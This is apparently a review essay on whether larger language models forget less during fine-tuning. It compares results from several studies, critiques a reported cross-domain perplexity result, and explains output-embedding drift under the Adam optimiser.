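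The largest model in the study, BLOOMZ-7.1B, forgot heavily. It lost about two thirds of its above-chance reading skill and nearly all of its much smaller margin above chance in domain knowledge. However, the study does not establish that larger models forget more. It covers only one order of tasks and no model above 7.1 billion parameters, limits that Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

In the same study, two models of the same size forgot very different amounts. LLaMA-7B's forgetting score on reasoning was 31.3%, while the score for Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, was 7.6%. Alpaca started slightly higher (60.1% against 58.7%), so it had at least as much room to fall. The equivalent comparison between BLOOM and BLOOMZ went the other way, with scores of 6.7% and 13.6%, although BLOOMZ started more than six points higher. A model's earlier training can evidently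 matter as much as its number of parameters.

### Babbage and Davinci

Headroom also limits how far a score can rise when researchers test whether training on one task helps with another. A small experiment with two OpenAI models, Babbage and the larger Davinci, used five mathematical tasks and three multiple-choice tasks. For each pair of tasks, researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 examples of task A and then on 10 examples of task B. They compared its score on task B with that of a copy fine-tuned on only the 10 examples.

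Across a range of tasks, the 200 examples of task A helped Babbage more than Davinci. The researchers suggested that as models grow, their ability to generalise improves more slowly than their ability at particular tasks. If so, a larger model would have less helpful transfer to offset any harm.

A commenter objected that Davinci probably did well on most of the tasks before any fine-tuning, leaving it less room to improve. In a hypothetical case where Babbage rose from 20% to 50% and Davinci from 85% to 95%, Babbage would gain three times as many points. But Davinci would eliminate two thirds of its errors, and Babbage less than two fifths. The commenter added that larger models often need fewer examples, so the 10 examples of task B may have taught Davinci most of what task A could have added.

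The commenter had not checked Davinci's starting scores, so the objection is plausible but unproven, though a comparison in percentage points cannot rule it out. The experiment also measured how much one task helped another, and a model that gains little from related tasks may still lose nothing on unrelated ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about negative transfer in either direction.

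### A newer test with similar tasks

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, returned to Luo and colleagues' question with newer models, and their results are harder to explain by headroom. They used the same five kinds of writing task, but with only 1,000 training examples each. They tuned instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5 at four sizes, using LoRA, and averaged the results over the five tasks and seven random seeds. They measured forgetting by the average score on six general tests, which included writing code and following precise instructions as well as multiple-choice questions.

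| Qwen2.5 size | Before | After | Points lost | Share of initial score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% |
| 3B | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% |
| 7B | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% |
| 14B | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% |

Riemer and colleagues considered whether larger models lost more simply because they had more to lose. They thought this explanation insufficient because the share of the initial score lost also rose with size. Their argument is incomplete because that share can mislead too, as in the four-option example above. Correcting for guessing weakens the trend but doesn't remove it. If we roughly assume that guessing would score 20% on average across the six tests, the models lost about 33%, 38%, 37% and 43% of their initial score above chance.

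The final scores are stronger evidence that size does not reliably protect general abilities. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points below the 7-billion-parameter model and slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. A floor on scores could explain why models of different sizes finish level, but not why a larger one finishes lower.

Even on the writing tasks themselves, the larger models improved only slightly. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 2.3, 2.1, 2.6 and 2.9 points on a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference answer.

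This result depends on the training recipe. Riemer and colleagues chose their settings after preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used them at every size, so the settings may have been too aggressive for the largest model. When they added a moderate penalty for departing from the base model's predictions, the losses shrank to 1.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 points and no longer rose steadily with size. Average gains on the new tasks also fell, from 2.5 to 1.8 points. Mixing in passages from a public web collection, as a stand-in for the original pre-training data, also reduced forgetting, but losses still rose with model size. They were 2.2, 4.1, 6.8 and 8.5 points with one passage added for each training example.

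Larger models can therefore forget more under a fixed training recipe, even after allowing for headroom. Riemer and colleagues did not look for the best recipe at each size, so larger models might not forget more when each size is trained with its best recipe.

### Forgetting by type of ability

An average over general tests can hide large changes in particular abilities. Thede and colleagues built the CapTrack test suite to measure those changes separately. It uses 28 existing benchmarks and groups the results by what has changed.

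| Group | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Latent competence | What the model can do when the prompt is as helpful as possible | Knowledge, reasoning, working in other languages |
| Default behaviour | What the model tends to do when the user has not specified it | Answer length, formatting, refusing a request |
| Protocol compliance | How reliably the model carries out instructions | Valid output formats, tool use, correct citations |

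After fine-tuning, a model may give shorter answers, or fail a test by returning correct answers in an invalid format, without having lost any knowledge. If a single score combines the effects of length, format and knowledge, a change in how the model answers can look like a loss of knowledge.

Thede and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model for one pass over 60,000 examples, half legal or medical and half general. They used the same low learning rate, 0.000001, for every model. They report each result as a percentage change from the base model's score.

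The legal version of their largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, shows why the separation matters. Its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%, while its scores rose by 0.4% on a difficult general-knowledge test and by 0.7% on following instructions. A tester who measured only general knowledge and instruction following would have concluded that the 80-billion-parameter model was unharmed.

Thede and colleagues compared forgetting in small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 to 80 billion) models. For most abilities, forgetting did not rise or fall consistently with size. In the exceptions they describe, larger models forgot less. The clearest exception was accuracy in citing sources, which fell more in smaller models. Small and medium models also had most of the losses in mathematics, completeness of answers and producing output in a required format.

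Differences between model families were often much larger than differences between model sizes. After legal fine-tuning, answer length and related measures fell by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models, but by only 3.4% in the Qwen models. Instruction-following scores fell by 13.5% in Llama, 2.9% in Gemma and 2.1% in Qwen.

These family differences make the size comparison less informative. Both groups contain a Qwen model, but only the large group contains a Llama and only the small group contains a Gemma. A difference between the groups could therefore come from size or from the mix of families, and the mix could also hide a real effect of size. The 80-billion-parameter model, unlike the other six, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total parameter count overstates its size relative to theirs.

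The scoring could also hide a benefit of size, because a percentage change from the base score makes models that start close to chance look better than they should, and those models are more likely to be small. This bias probably matters less here than it did for BLOOMZ, because even the smallest models in CapTrack are far more capable. Thede and colleagues also caution that some of the measured changes are not harmful. For example, shorter answers may be better for a user who wants concision.

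The training method made a clearer difference than size did. Thede and colleagues compared ordinary instruction fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers, and uses a frozen copy of the base model to limit how far the model changes. When both methods used the same amount of data, mix of domains and learning rate, average scores fell by about 12.7% with instruction fine-tuning and 2.7% with preference optimisation.

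CapTrack therefore supports only the claim that the number of parameters did not reliably predict how much a model would forget when the model family, the ability tested and the training method also varied. It does not show that size has no effect when those are held fixed.

### Heavy losses from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, kept the model family and training data the same, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate. They fine-tuned every parameter of four Qwen3 models on science questions with worked reasoning for five passes through the data. They averaged the scores on five general tests of graduate-level science, broad knowledge, school mathematics, coding and instruction following. In separate runs, they made two passes and included a 32-billion-parameter model.

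| Qwen3 size | Before | After five passes | Points lost, five passes | Points lost, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 68.4 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 4B | 78.8 | 42.3 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| 8B | 81.0 | 47.1 | 33.9 | 25.5 |
| 14B | 82.6 | 44.9 | 37.7 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 82.6 | not tested | not tested | 15.6 |

After five passes, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered scores by 30 to 38 points at every size. From smallest to largest, the models lost 44%, 46%, 42% and 46% of their initial scores, so an eightfold increase in parameters made almost no difference. As in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model ended with a lower score than a model about half its size.

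Headroom does not explain most of this result. Code and instruction-following account for more than 60% of the average loss at every size, and a model can't pass a coding test by guessing among options. The coding score fell by 60, 62, 56 and 57 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Chavan and colleagues observed that the tuned models often stopped writing code that would run or following a requested format. As in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, some of the damage may be to the form of the answers rather than to knowledge, but a user would still receive code that does not work.

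The graduate-level science test, GPQA-Diamond, is the exception. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% and a weaker model has less to lose. The smallest model fell from 38.4% to 27.3% and the largest from 62.1% to 39.9%. The smallest lost half as many points, but a larger share of its above-chance score. From smallest to largest, the four models lost 83%, 76%, 70% and 60% of that score, so by this measure forgetting fell steadily with size. The test has only 198 questions, which makes the individual figures uncertain, though the trend is consistent across the four models. Whether size appears to help in these fine-tuning runs therefore depends on the test.

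The two-pass runs give more support to the idea that size protects. Losses rose between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and then fell, from 27.1 points at 4 billion to 15.6 at 32 billion. All of these models except the smallest started within about four points of one another, so the fall does not depend much on how the loss is expressed. The extra passes also did not help the larger models on the science questions themselves. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 82.3% in the two-pass runs and 78.0% in the five-pass runs. The five-pass runs may therefore show no benefit from size because the models had trained for too long.

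Chavan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for all these runs, without tuning it for each model size. Joshi and colleagues found that lower learning rates and smaller batches can greatly reduce forgetting for almost the same gain. Chavan and colleagues' results therefore show how the models performed under one training setup, not the best each could have done.

The choice of training data had a larger effect than the choice of model size. Chavan and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to the 8-billion-parameter model separately on four domains. Its average general score fell by 25.5 points after training on science, 44.7 after medicine, 46.3 after pathology and 57.3 after finance. The finance model gained only 1.8 points on finance questions, and the medical model became slightly worse at medicine. A developer who used the science result to predict the loss from finance training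 would have underestimated it by more than half, even at the same model size.

Chavan and colleagues mainly set out to test a way of limiting the damage, which they call subspace tuning. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Subspace tuning removes the part of each update that lies along the strongest 99% of those directions, so the model learns only through the rest.

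With this restriction, size helped in the five-pass runs. From smallest to largest, the models lost 8.0, 3.6, 0.9 and 0.9 points, compared with more than 30 under ordinary fine-tuning. All but the smallest also did at least as well on the science questions with the restriction as without it. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% with it and 78.0% without, while the smallest model scored 67.1% and 69.5%. In these experiments, the larger models could learn the new material with very little forgetting, but not through ordinary fine-tuning.

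## The report of a 20-billion-parameter model that scored better outside its training domain

Al-Zuraiqi reports that, after training on Wikipedia text, a 20-billion-parameter model had a perplexity 84.3% lower on text from another domain than on text from its training domain. Two smaller models did worse outside their training domain, as one would expect. Al-Zuraiqi concludes that transfer between domains becomes more viable as models grow. The published figures do not support that conclusion, mainly because the 84.3% difference comes from the largest model's very poor score on its own training domain.

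### How the method works

Al-Zuraiqi wanted organisations to be able to share what a model has learned without sharing the training data. A hospital, for example, could train a few layers of a model on patient records and pass on only those layers. Models of this kind have an embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, then a stack of processing layers, then an output layer, which produces the next-token probabilities. The procedure has five steps:

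1. Copy three consecutive layers from the middle of the stack, such as layers 4 to 6 of the 12 in GPT-2.
2. Connect the copy directly to the model's own embedding and output layers, which makes a very shallow language model. Keep the embedding layer frozen.
3. Train this shallow model for five passes over 1,000 samples of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The samples average 156 tokens, so there are about 156,000 tokens in all.
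4. Save the trained layers and put them into a full model in place of three of its own.
5. Train briefly again so that the new layers work with their neighbours.

Al-Zuraiqi tried two versions of the last step. One retrains the inserted layers and the layer on each side of them. The other adds a small linear "bridge" at each end of the inserted block. Al-Zuraiqi does not say which version produced the cross-domain results.

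This is an unusual kind of narrow fine-tuning because the layers learn to work directly on embeddings during step 3, but in the full model they receive the output of other layers. If they fit poorly there, they could damage the whole model. This risk is lower when every layer stays in place.

The method seemed to work well in the main experiment. On WikiText test samples, GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI's open model with 20.9 billion parameters) had a perplexity of 34.56 after the transplant, compared with 98.37 after LoRA and 397.78 with no training.

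### The cross-domain result

Al-Zuraiqi then tested the WikiText-trained versions of three models on a different dataset. The table gives perplexities and, in brackets, the equivalent losses in nats.

| Model | Parameters | Source domain | Other domain | Transfer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 558.1 (6.32) | 732.9 (6.60) | +31.3% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 1,083.1 (6.99) | 1,886.6 (7.54) | +74.2% |
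| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9B | 11,932.4 (9.39) | 1,878.8 (7.54) | −84.3% |

Al-Zuraiqi calls the last result unexpected and offers two hypotheses. One is that large models form "more abstract, domain-agnostic representations" during pre-training. The other is that, in a large enough model, training the transplanted layers acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Al-Zuraiqi adds that training on so little text may still cause overfitting that would not show up in a test in another domain.

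Both mechanisms are possible in principle, and other experiments provide more direct evidence about them. But if either had made the largest model better at general text, that model should have scored well on the other domain.

### Where the negative penalty comes from

GPT-OSS-20B did no better on the other domain than TinyLlama, which has about a nineteenth as many parameters. Their losses there differ by only 0.004 nats, and GPT-2, the smallest of the three models, had the lowest loss. GPT-OSS-20B's penalty is negative because its perplexity was even higher on the source domain. If it had matched TinyLlama's source perplexity of 1,083.1, its penalty would have been about +73%, almost the same as TinyLlama's.

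The model's perplexity of 11,932 on the kind of text it had just trained on is equivalent to an even choice among nearly 12,000 tokens. The other five scores are also poor. For comparison, the much smaller Pythia-160M had a perplexity of 228.5 early in its pre-training, although on different test text.

The penalties also do not fall steadily with size. They more than double between GPT-2 and TinyLlama, so the evidence that scale helps comes from one model.

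Calculating forgetting requires the base models' scores on the other domain, which are missing for all three models, and even a large transfer penalty may not come from fine-tuning. *JARQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, reports that the original Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity of 5.02 on WikiText-2 and 8.95 on C4, a collection of web pages. That difference would count as a transfer penalty of 78%, slightly more than TinyLlama's, even though the model had no narrow fine-tuning.

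A negative penalty could also exist before fine-tuning. Al-Zuraiqi mentions code and medical text as test domains, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pre-training data focused on science, coding and general knowledge. GPT-OSS-20B may therefore have scored better on one of those domains than on Wikipedia from the start.

The main experiment includes base scores on WikiText, which allow a rough check. Subtracting the gain on the source domain from log(1 + penalty) leaves the sum of the base model's gap between the domains and its forgetting.

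| Model | Base perplexity on WikiText | Gain on source, nats | Gap plus forgetting, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 697.76 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| TinyLlama | 1,493.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 397.78 | −3.40 | 1.55 |

On these figures, training raised GPT-OSS-20B's perplexity on its own source domain about 30-fold. The part of the penalty that could be due to forgetting is also largest for this model. This check assumes that both experiments used comparable source tests, which may be wrong, so it shows only that the largest model could have forgotten the most.

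### Conflicting scores for the same models

After the transplant, GPT-OSS-20B has a source perplexity of 34.56 in the main experiment and 11,932.4 in the cross-domain experiment, a 345-fold difference. Al-Zuraiqi attributes this to a more challenging test set in the cross-domain evaluation. That would explain high perplexities on the other domain, but the source domain is supposed to be the one the model trained on. If the source test was that much harder, it no longer measured performance on the training domain.

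A harder test also doesn't explain why source perplexity rose so unevenly, by 32-fold for GPT-2 and 20-fold for TinyLlama. With the source scores from the main experiment, the penalties would be roughly 4,100% for GPT-2, 3,400% for TinyLlama and 5,300% for the 20-billion-parameter model, so the largest model would look worst. These figures are no better as estimates, because they mix results from different tests, but they show that the sign of the 20-billion-parameter result depends on which source score one uses.

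Other results in the paper conflict similarly. Fully fine-tuned GPT-2 has a perplexity of 1,352.05 in one comparison and 35.50 in another, although Al-Zuraiqi describes both as using 1,000 training samples. With LoRA, the figures are 668.40 and 38.51, but the two runs differ in the number of trained parameters. In tests of where to insert the new layers, TinyLlama and GPT-OSS-20B both reached a perplexity of 1.00. A model can reach that score only by giving almost every next token a probability close to one, which is implausible for ordinary prose it has not memorised.

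### Base models that score too badly

The base scores are also far worse than other published figures for the same models. Al-Zuraiqi reports a perplexity of 697.76 for GPT-2 on WikiText without any training. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) cites 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and results in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) imply a starting perplexity of about 63. In the latter paper, removing a tenth of GPT-2's attention heads by a crude rule raised its perplexity to 611, which is still better than Al-Zuraiqi's figure for the intact model.

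The same problem occurs with GPT-OSS-20B. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of 2.46 on WikiText for this model, which is a perplexity of about 11.7 if the logarithm is natural. Al-Zuraiqi reports a perplexity of 397.78.

Some variation in perplexity is normal because researchers split the test text differently. *GPTQ* (2022) describes a common procedure, which joins the whole text and splits it into segments of 2,048 tokens. Overlapping the segments gives the model more context, which lowers perplexity. *Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost via Length-Aware Attention Priors* (2026) lists GPT-2 Large at 19.44 without overlap and 16.44 with it. Al-Zuraiqi's short samples provide less context than either method, which would raise perplexity, but probably not to 700.

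One possible cause is padding, the filler tokens added to make every sample the same length. The samples average 156 tokens and the maximum length was 512. If the evaluation padded every sample to the maximum and scored the filler, about 70% of the scored tokens would be padding. A model would predict padding badly at first and almost perfectly after a few passes of training, which would fit the very high scores before training and the very low ones after it. This is only a guess, but someone could check it in the public code repository that Al-Zuraiqi lists.

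### Perplexities from different tokenisers

Even accurate perplexities would not be directly comparable across these models, because each model divides text into tokens differently. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, TinyLlama has 32,000, and OpenAI reports 201,088 for GPT-OSS-20B.

A larger vocabulary contains more whole words, so it usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token carries more information and is harder to predict. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, warns that models with larger vocabularies tend to have higher perplexities, partly for this reason.

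*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) sets out the two relevant formulas, where L is the total loss over a text:

perplexity per token = exp(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = exp(L / number of words)

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 4,000 nats on a passage of 1,000 words, so they predict the passage equally well. The first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,100. Their perplexities per token are 21.7 and 38.0, but both have a perplexity per word of 54.6.

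The transfer penalty compares two scores from the same model, which removes some of this distortion, but the rest remains if the tokeniser splits words more finely in one domain than in the other. For example, a medical text may contain many drug names that the tokeniser breaks into short, predictable pieces. If the source text averages 1.1 tokens per word and the medical text 2.0, losses of 4.4 and 6.0 nats per word become 4.0 and 3.0 nats per token. The penalty is then −63%, even though the medical words were harder to predict.

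*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends measures based on words or bytes instead. One is bits per byte, which is the total loss, converted from nats to bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Al-Zuraiqi reports only ordinary perplexity.

These measures allow a fairer comparison of complete models, but they do not isolate the effect of size. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that bits per byte equals tokens per byte multiplied by bits per token, and both depend on the tokeniser. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* likewise treats the tokeniser as part of the model, and accepts comparisons of word-level perplexity only between models with the same tokeniser.

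The tokeniser alone does not explain GPT-OSS-20B's source score of 11,932, because the model used the same tokeniser when it scored 34.56. Its large vocabulary may still have raised its perplexities somewhat.

### Three unrelated models and one set of results

Besides size and vocabulary, the three models differ in their pre-training data and designs, since they come from separate families. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI had also trained it to reason step by step and use tools. With one model at each size, any of these differences could have caused the result.

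The training may also have differed between models. Al-Zuraiqi reports 21.3 million trained parameters for GPT-2, which matches three of its layers, and 3.05 billion for GPT-OSS-20B. By the counts in OpenAI's model card, three layers of GPT-OSS-20B contain about 2.47 billion parameters and the output layer another 0.58 billion, for a total of 3.05 billion. So GPT-OSS-20B's output layer may have changed during training, while GPT-2's did not.

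Al-Zuraiqi states that all experiments used one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. An appendix mentions three seeds for charts of other experiments, but the cross-domain results have no error bars or repeated runs, so a single failed run could have produced the score of 11,932.

The paper also states that the pattern held in three domains: WikiText, code from GitHub and medical text. But it gives only one pair of scores per model and does not name the domain used for the out-of-domain score. WikiText is the training domain, so at most the other two could test transfer. Readers could assess the claim if the paper gave separate scores for code and medical text, along with the scores from before fine-tuning.

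### Source drop and target drop

A model can score differently on two domains simply because one is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate this effect from the effect of training on the wrong domain. They define two quantities, using scores for which higher is better:

source drop = score when trained and tested on the source domain − score when trained on the source domain and tested on the other

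target drop = score when trained and tested on the other domain − score when trained on the source domain and tested on the other

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 for both. The same model would score 80 on B if it had trained on B, and 70 on C if it had trained on C. The target drop is therefore 5 for B and −5 for C. Training on A gives a lower score on B than training on B would, but a higher score on C than training on C would. The fall from 90 on A to 75 on C reflects only the difficulty of C.

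The two quantities differ by exactly the gap in difficulty:

source drop = target drop + (score when trained and tested on the source − score when trained and tested on the other)

Calderon and colleagues measured both across more than 14,000 pairings of training and test domains, with 21 models and seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the gap in difficulty accounted for more than 90% of the variation in source drop in all three text-generation tasks. It accounted for 83% in logical inference and 75% in question answering, but only 34% and 27% in the two sentiment tasks. They conclude that a large source drop often means the new domain is harder, not that the model has failed to generalise.

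Lower loss is better, so for Al-Zuraiqi's results the source drop is the loss on the other domain minus the loss on the source domain. This is the transfer penalty on a logarithmic scale. It is 0.27 nats for GPT-2, 0.55 for TinyLlama and −1.85 for GPT-OSS-20B. The figures for the two smaller models may be positive only because the other domain's text was harder to predict.

The target drop is unknown for all three models, because Al-Zuraiqi does not report training any of them on the other domain. It could be large for GPT-OSS-20B. If a copy trained on the other domain reached a perplexity of 34.56 there, as the WikiText version did in the main experiment, the target drop would be about 4 nats despite the penalty of −84.3%. Calderon and colleagues found many cases in which a model scored higher on the new domain but would have scored higher still with training there.

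A model can have a large target drop without having forgotten anything about the other domain. Its score there may be the same as before training, but much lower than it would have been if the model had been trained on that domain.

Calderon and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the same family, including DeBERTa models from 70 million to 435 million parameters and T5 models from 60 million to 737 million. The larger models generally had smaller drops, most clearly in classification tasks. For each task, Calderon and colleagues used every domain for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel out in the average drop. Al-Zuraiqi trained only on WikiText, so any difference in difficulty between the two test sets is counted as part of the penalty.

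## Is it the model's size or the amount of training it receives?

Even with well-chosen test sets, a comparison between model sizes can mislead if the models did not receive equivalent training. Suppose a team fine-tunes a 410-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model on the same 40 million tokens. The smaller model gets about one token per 10 parameters, and the larger one about one per 300. Teams also tend to train larger models at lower learning rates. If the larger model forgets less, its size may have protected it, or the training may have changed it less.

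One measure of a model's training dose is tokens per parameter, the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of parameters. The dose also depends on the learning rate and the number of update steps.

Even a team with a fixed dataset needs to know why a larger model forgot less. If a lower learning rate would protect a small model just as well, the team does not need the more expensive large model. And if the large model forgot less only because it learned less, it has not adequately learned the task it was fine-tuned for.

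### Forgetting after 40 million tokens of Korean

Han and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training most directly. They trained existing models on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without replay, and measured how far the loss rose on English text and code. For each model they tried several learning rates and kept the one at which it learned the most Korean, choosing the lower rate when two worked about equally well. The table shows four models from the Pythia family.

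| Pythia size | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Forgetting, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.0988 | 0.0001 | 0.664 |
| 1.4B | 0.0284 | 0.0001 | 0.473 |
| 6.9B | 0.0058 | 0.00003 | 0.109 |
| 12B | 0.0034 | 0.00003 | 0.101 |

Forgetting falls steadily as model size increases. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the number of training tokens per parameter falls in inverse proportion to size. Han and colleagues concede that these results cannot separate the effect of size from that of tokens per parameter.

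The learning rate also changes with model size. Forgetting fell by 29% between the two models trained at 0.0001 and by 7% between the two trained at 0.00003. The largest drop, 77%, came between 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, where the learning rate also fell by more than two thirds.

### How training damages tokens that the new text leaves out

Han and colleagues traced much of this forgetting to one part of the model, and the way it happens helps show which kind of dose matters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these lists to score possible next tokens. The damage builds up as follows:

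1. The model summarises the text so far as another list of numbers, h. The score for token t is h · w, where w is that token's output embedding. The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities.
2. The gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change w, is (p − 1)h for the correct next token and ph for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The optimiser moves against the gradient. This moves the correct token's embedding towards h and every other embedding away from it.
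3. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is never the correct next token, so training only ever pushes its embedding away. Each push is tiny, because the model gives the word a tiny probability, but the pushes all go in roughly the same direction.
4. The Adam optimiser turns these tiny gradients into full-sized steps.
5. After many steps, the embeddings of the missing tokens have drifted a long way. The model then gives those tokens too little probability when it reads English or code again.

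Step 4 follows from Adam's update rule. Leaving out a separate term that shrinks the weights slightly, each step is

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, √v is a running measure of its typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient keeps the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size and the fraction is close to 1. A steady gradient of 10⁻³ gives a step equal to the learning rate, and a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ still gives 91% of it. When gradients keep changing sign, they cancel out in m, and the parameter makes little progress.

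To test whether this drift causes forgetting, Han and colleagues froze one group of parameters at a time. In five of the six settings where they tried this, freezing the output-embedding values with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of forgetting without reducing how much Korean the models learned. Freezing the equivalent values in the input embeddings changed forgetting by less than 2%. An input embedding changes only when its token appears in the text, so the embeddings of missing tokens don't drift. In the sixth setting, a 160-million-parameter model had collapsed at its chosen learning rate, and freezing helped only when they lowered the rate.

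This explanation does not account for all forgetting. When Han and colleagues trained the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting, most of which came from changes deeper in the network. Drift in the output embeddings matters most when the new text leaves out much of the old vocabulary, as Korean does.

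### Slowing the drift

Han and colleagues slowed the drift by raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings. With the higher value, a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves by only 0.1% of the learning rate at each step. They left ε unchanged in the rest of the network, where a higher value can also slow useful learning.

Across seven settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the change reduced forgetting by 39% to 68%. In the 12-billion-parameter model, forgetting fell from 0.101 to 0.035 nats. In the main runs, which used three random seeds per setting, the models learned at least as much Korean as without the change. With six seeds, the 410-million-parameter model learned 7% less on average, and two of its six runs showed little benefit.

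The change removed a larger share of forgetting at 12 billion parameters (65%) than at 410 million (44%), so a large model is evidently still affected by the drift. The change also has to be made during training. When Han and colleagues tried to undo the shared part of the drift afterwards, they recovered less than 5% of the loss.

Adam's update rule also casts some doubt on tokens per parameter as the measure of dose. Adam moves a parameter with a steady gradient by about the learning rate at each step, whether the model has 410 million parameters or 12 billion. The distance the parameter moves should therefore depend mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

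### Were the largest models underfed?

Han and colleagues argue that their largest models forgot little because they were "underfed", not because they were large. To test this, they extended training to 160 million tokens and measured forgetting throughout.

| Korean tokens | 6.9B, learning rate 0.00003 | 12B, learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.238 | 0.044 |
| 80 million | 0.311 | 0.070 |
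| 120 million | 0.311 | 0.076 |
| 160 million | 0.305 | 0.076 |

More text increased forgetting at first, but forgetting levelled off after 80 million tokens in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and after 120 million in the larger one. The first row is not comparable with the earlier 40-million-token results. The learning rate had fallen by the end of those runs, as is usual, but here it was still high because the run was far from finished. This probably explains why the 6.9-billion-parameter model shows 0.238 nats in this table and only 0.109 in the earlier one.

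Comparing finished runs is a fairer way to test the effect of the amount of text. At the same starting learning rate, the 6.9-billion-parameter model forgot 0.109 nats after a complete run of 40 million tokens and 0.305 nats after one of 160 million. Four times as much text almost tripled the forgetting, which supports the claim that the short run understated how much the model could forget.

The longer run also brings this model close to the 1.4-billion-parameter one in tokens per parameter.

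| Pythia size | Korean tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Forgetting, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 40 million | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.473 |
| 6.9B | 160 million | 0.023 | 0.00003 | 0.305 |

After training on 40 million tokens, the larger model had forgotten 0.364 nats less than the 1.4-billion-parameter model had after the same amount. When the two had similar numbers of tokens per parameter, the gap was a little over half smaller, at 0.168 nats. The remaining gap could come from size, but the smaller model also trained at more than three times the learning rate, over a schedule a quarter as long. In two other models, lowering the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 cut forgetting by about three quarters. If it did the same here, the smaller model would forget less than the larger one.

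The results at 12 billion parameters also suggest that the learning rate can matter more than the amount of text. Forgetting was 0.101 nats after training on 40 million tokens at a learning rate of 0.00003, but only 0.076 nats after 160 million tokens at 0.00001.

Tokens per parameter does not predict forgetting well across model families either. OLMo-2-1B received 0.027 tokens per parameter, almost the same as Pythia-1.4B, but forgot more than twice as much (1.137 nats), though it was also trained at three times the learning rate.

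The evidence therefore supports part of the claim. The largest models had been trained lightly, and they forgot more when trained more. But the evidence does not show that they would forget as much as small models if trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. To match the 410-million-parameter model on this measure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model would need about 680 million tokens of Korean and the 12-billion-parameter model about 1.2 billion.

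### The same learning rate at different sizes

Training every size at the same learning rate does not remove the problem, and Han and colleagues report enough runs to show why. The table gives forgetting after 40 million Korean tokens for their smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Learning rate | 160M | 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.49 | below 0.025 |
| 0.00003 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.0003 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
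| 0.001 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The large model forgets far less at the two lower rates but more at the two higher ones. A researcher who tested only one rate could conclude that larger size reduces forgetting or increases it, depending on the rate.

The small model learned the most Korean at a learning rate of 0.0003. At the same rate, the 12-billion-parameter model broke down and ended up worse at Korean than when it started. The same learning rate can therefore affect models of different sizes differently, which weakens the size comparisons by Riemer and colleagues and by Chavan and colleagues, who used equal rates. Unequal rates also weaken the comparison by Bethune and colleagues.

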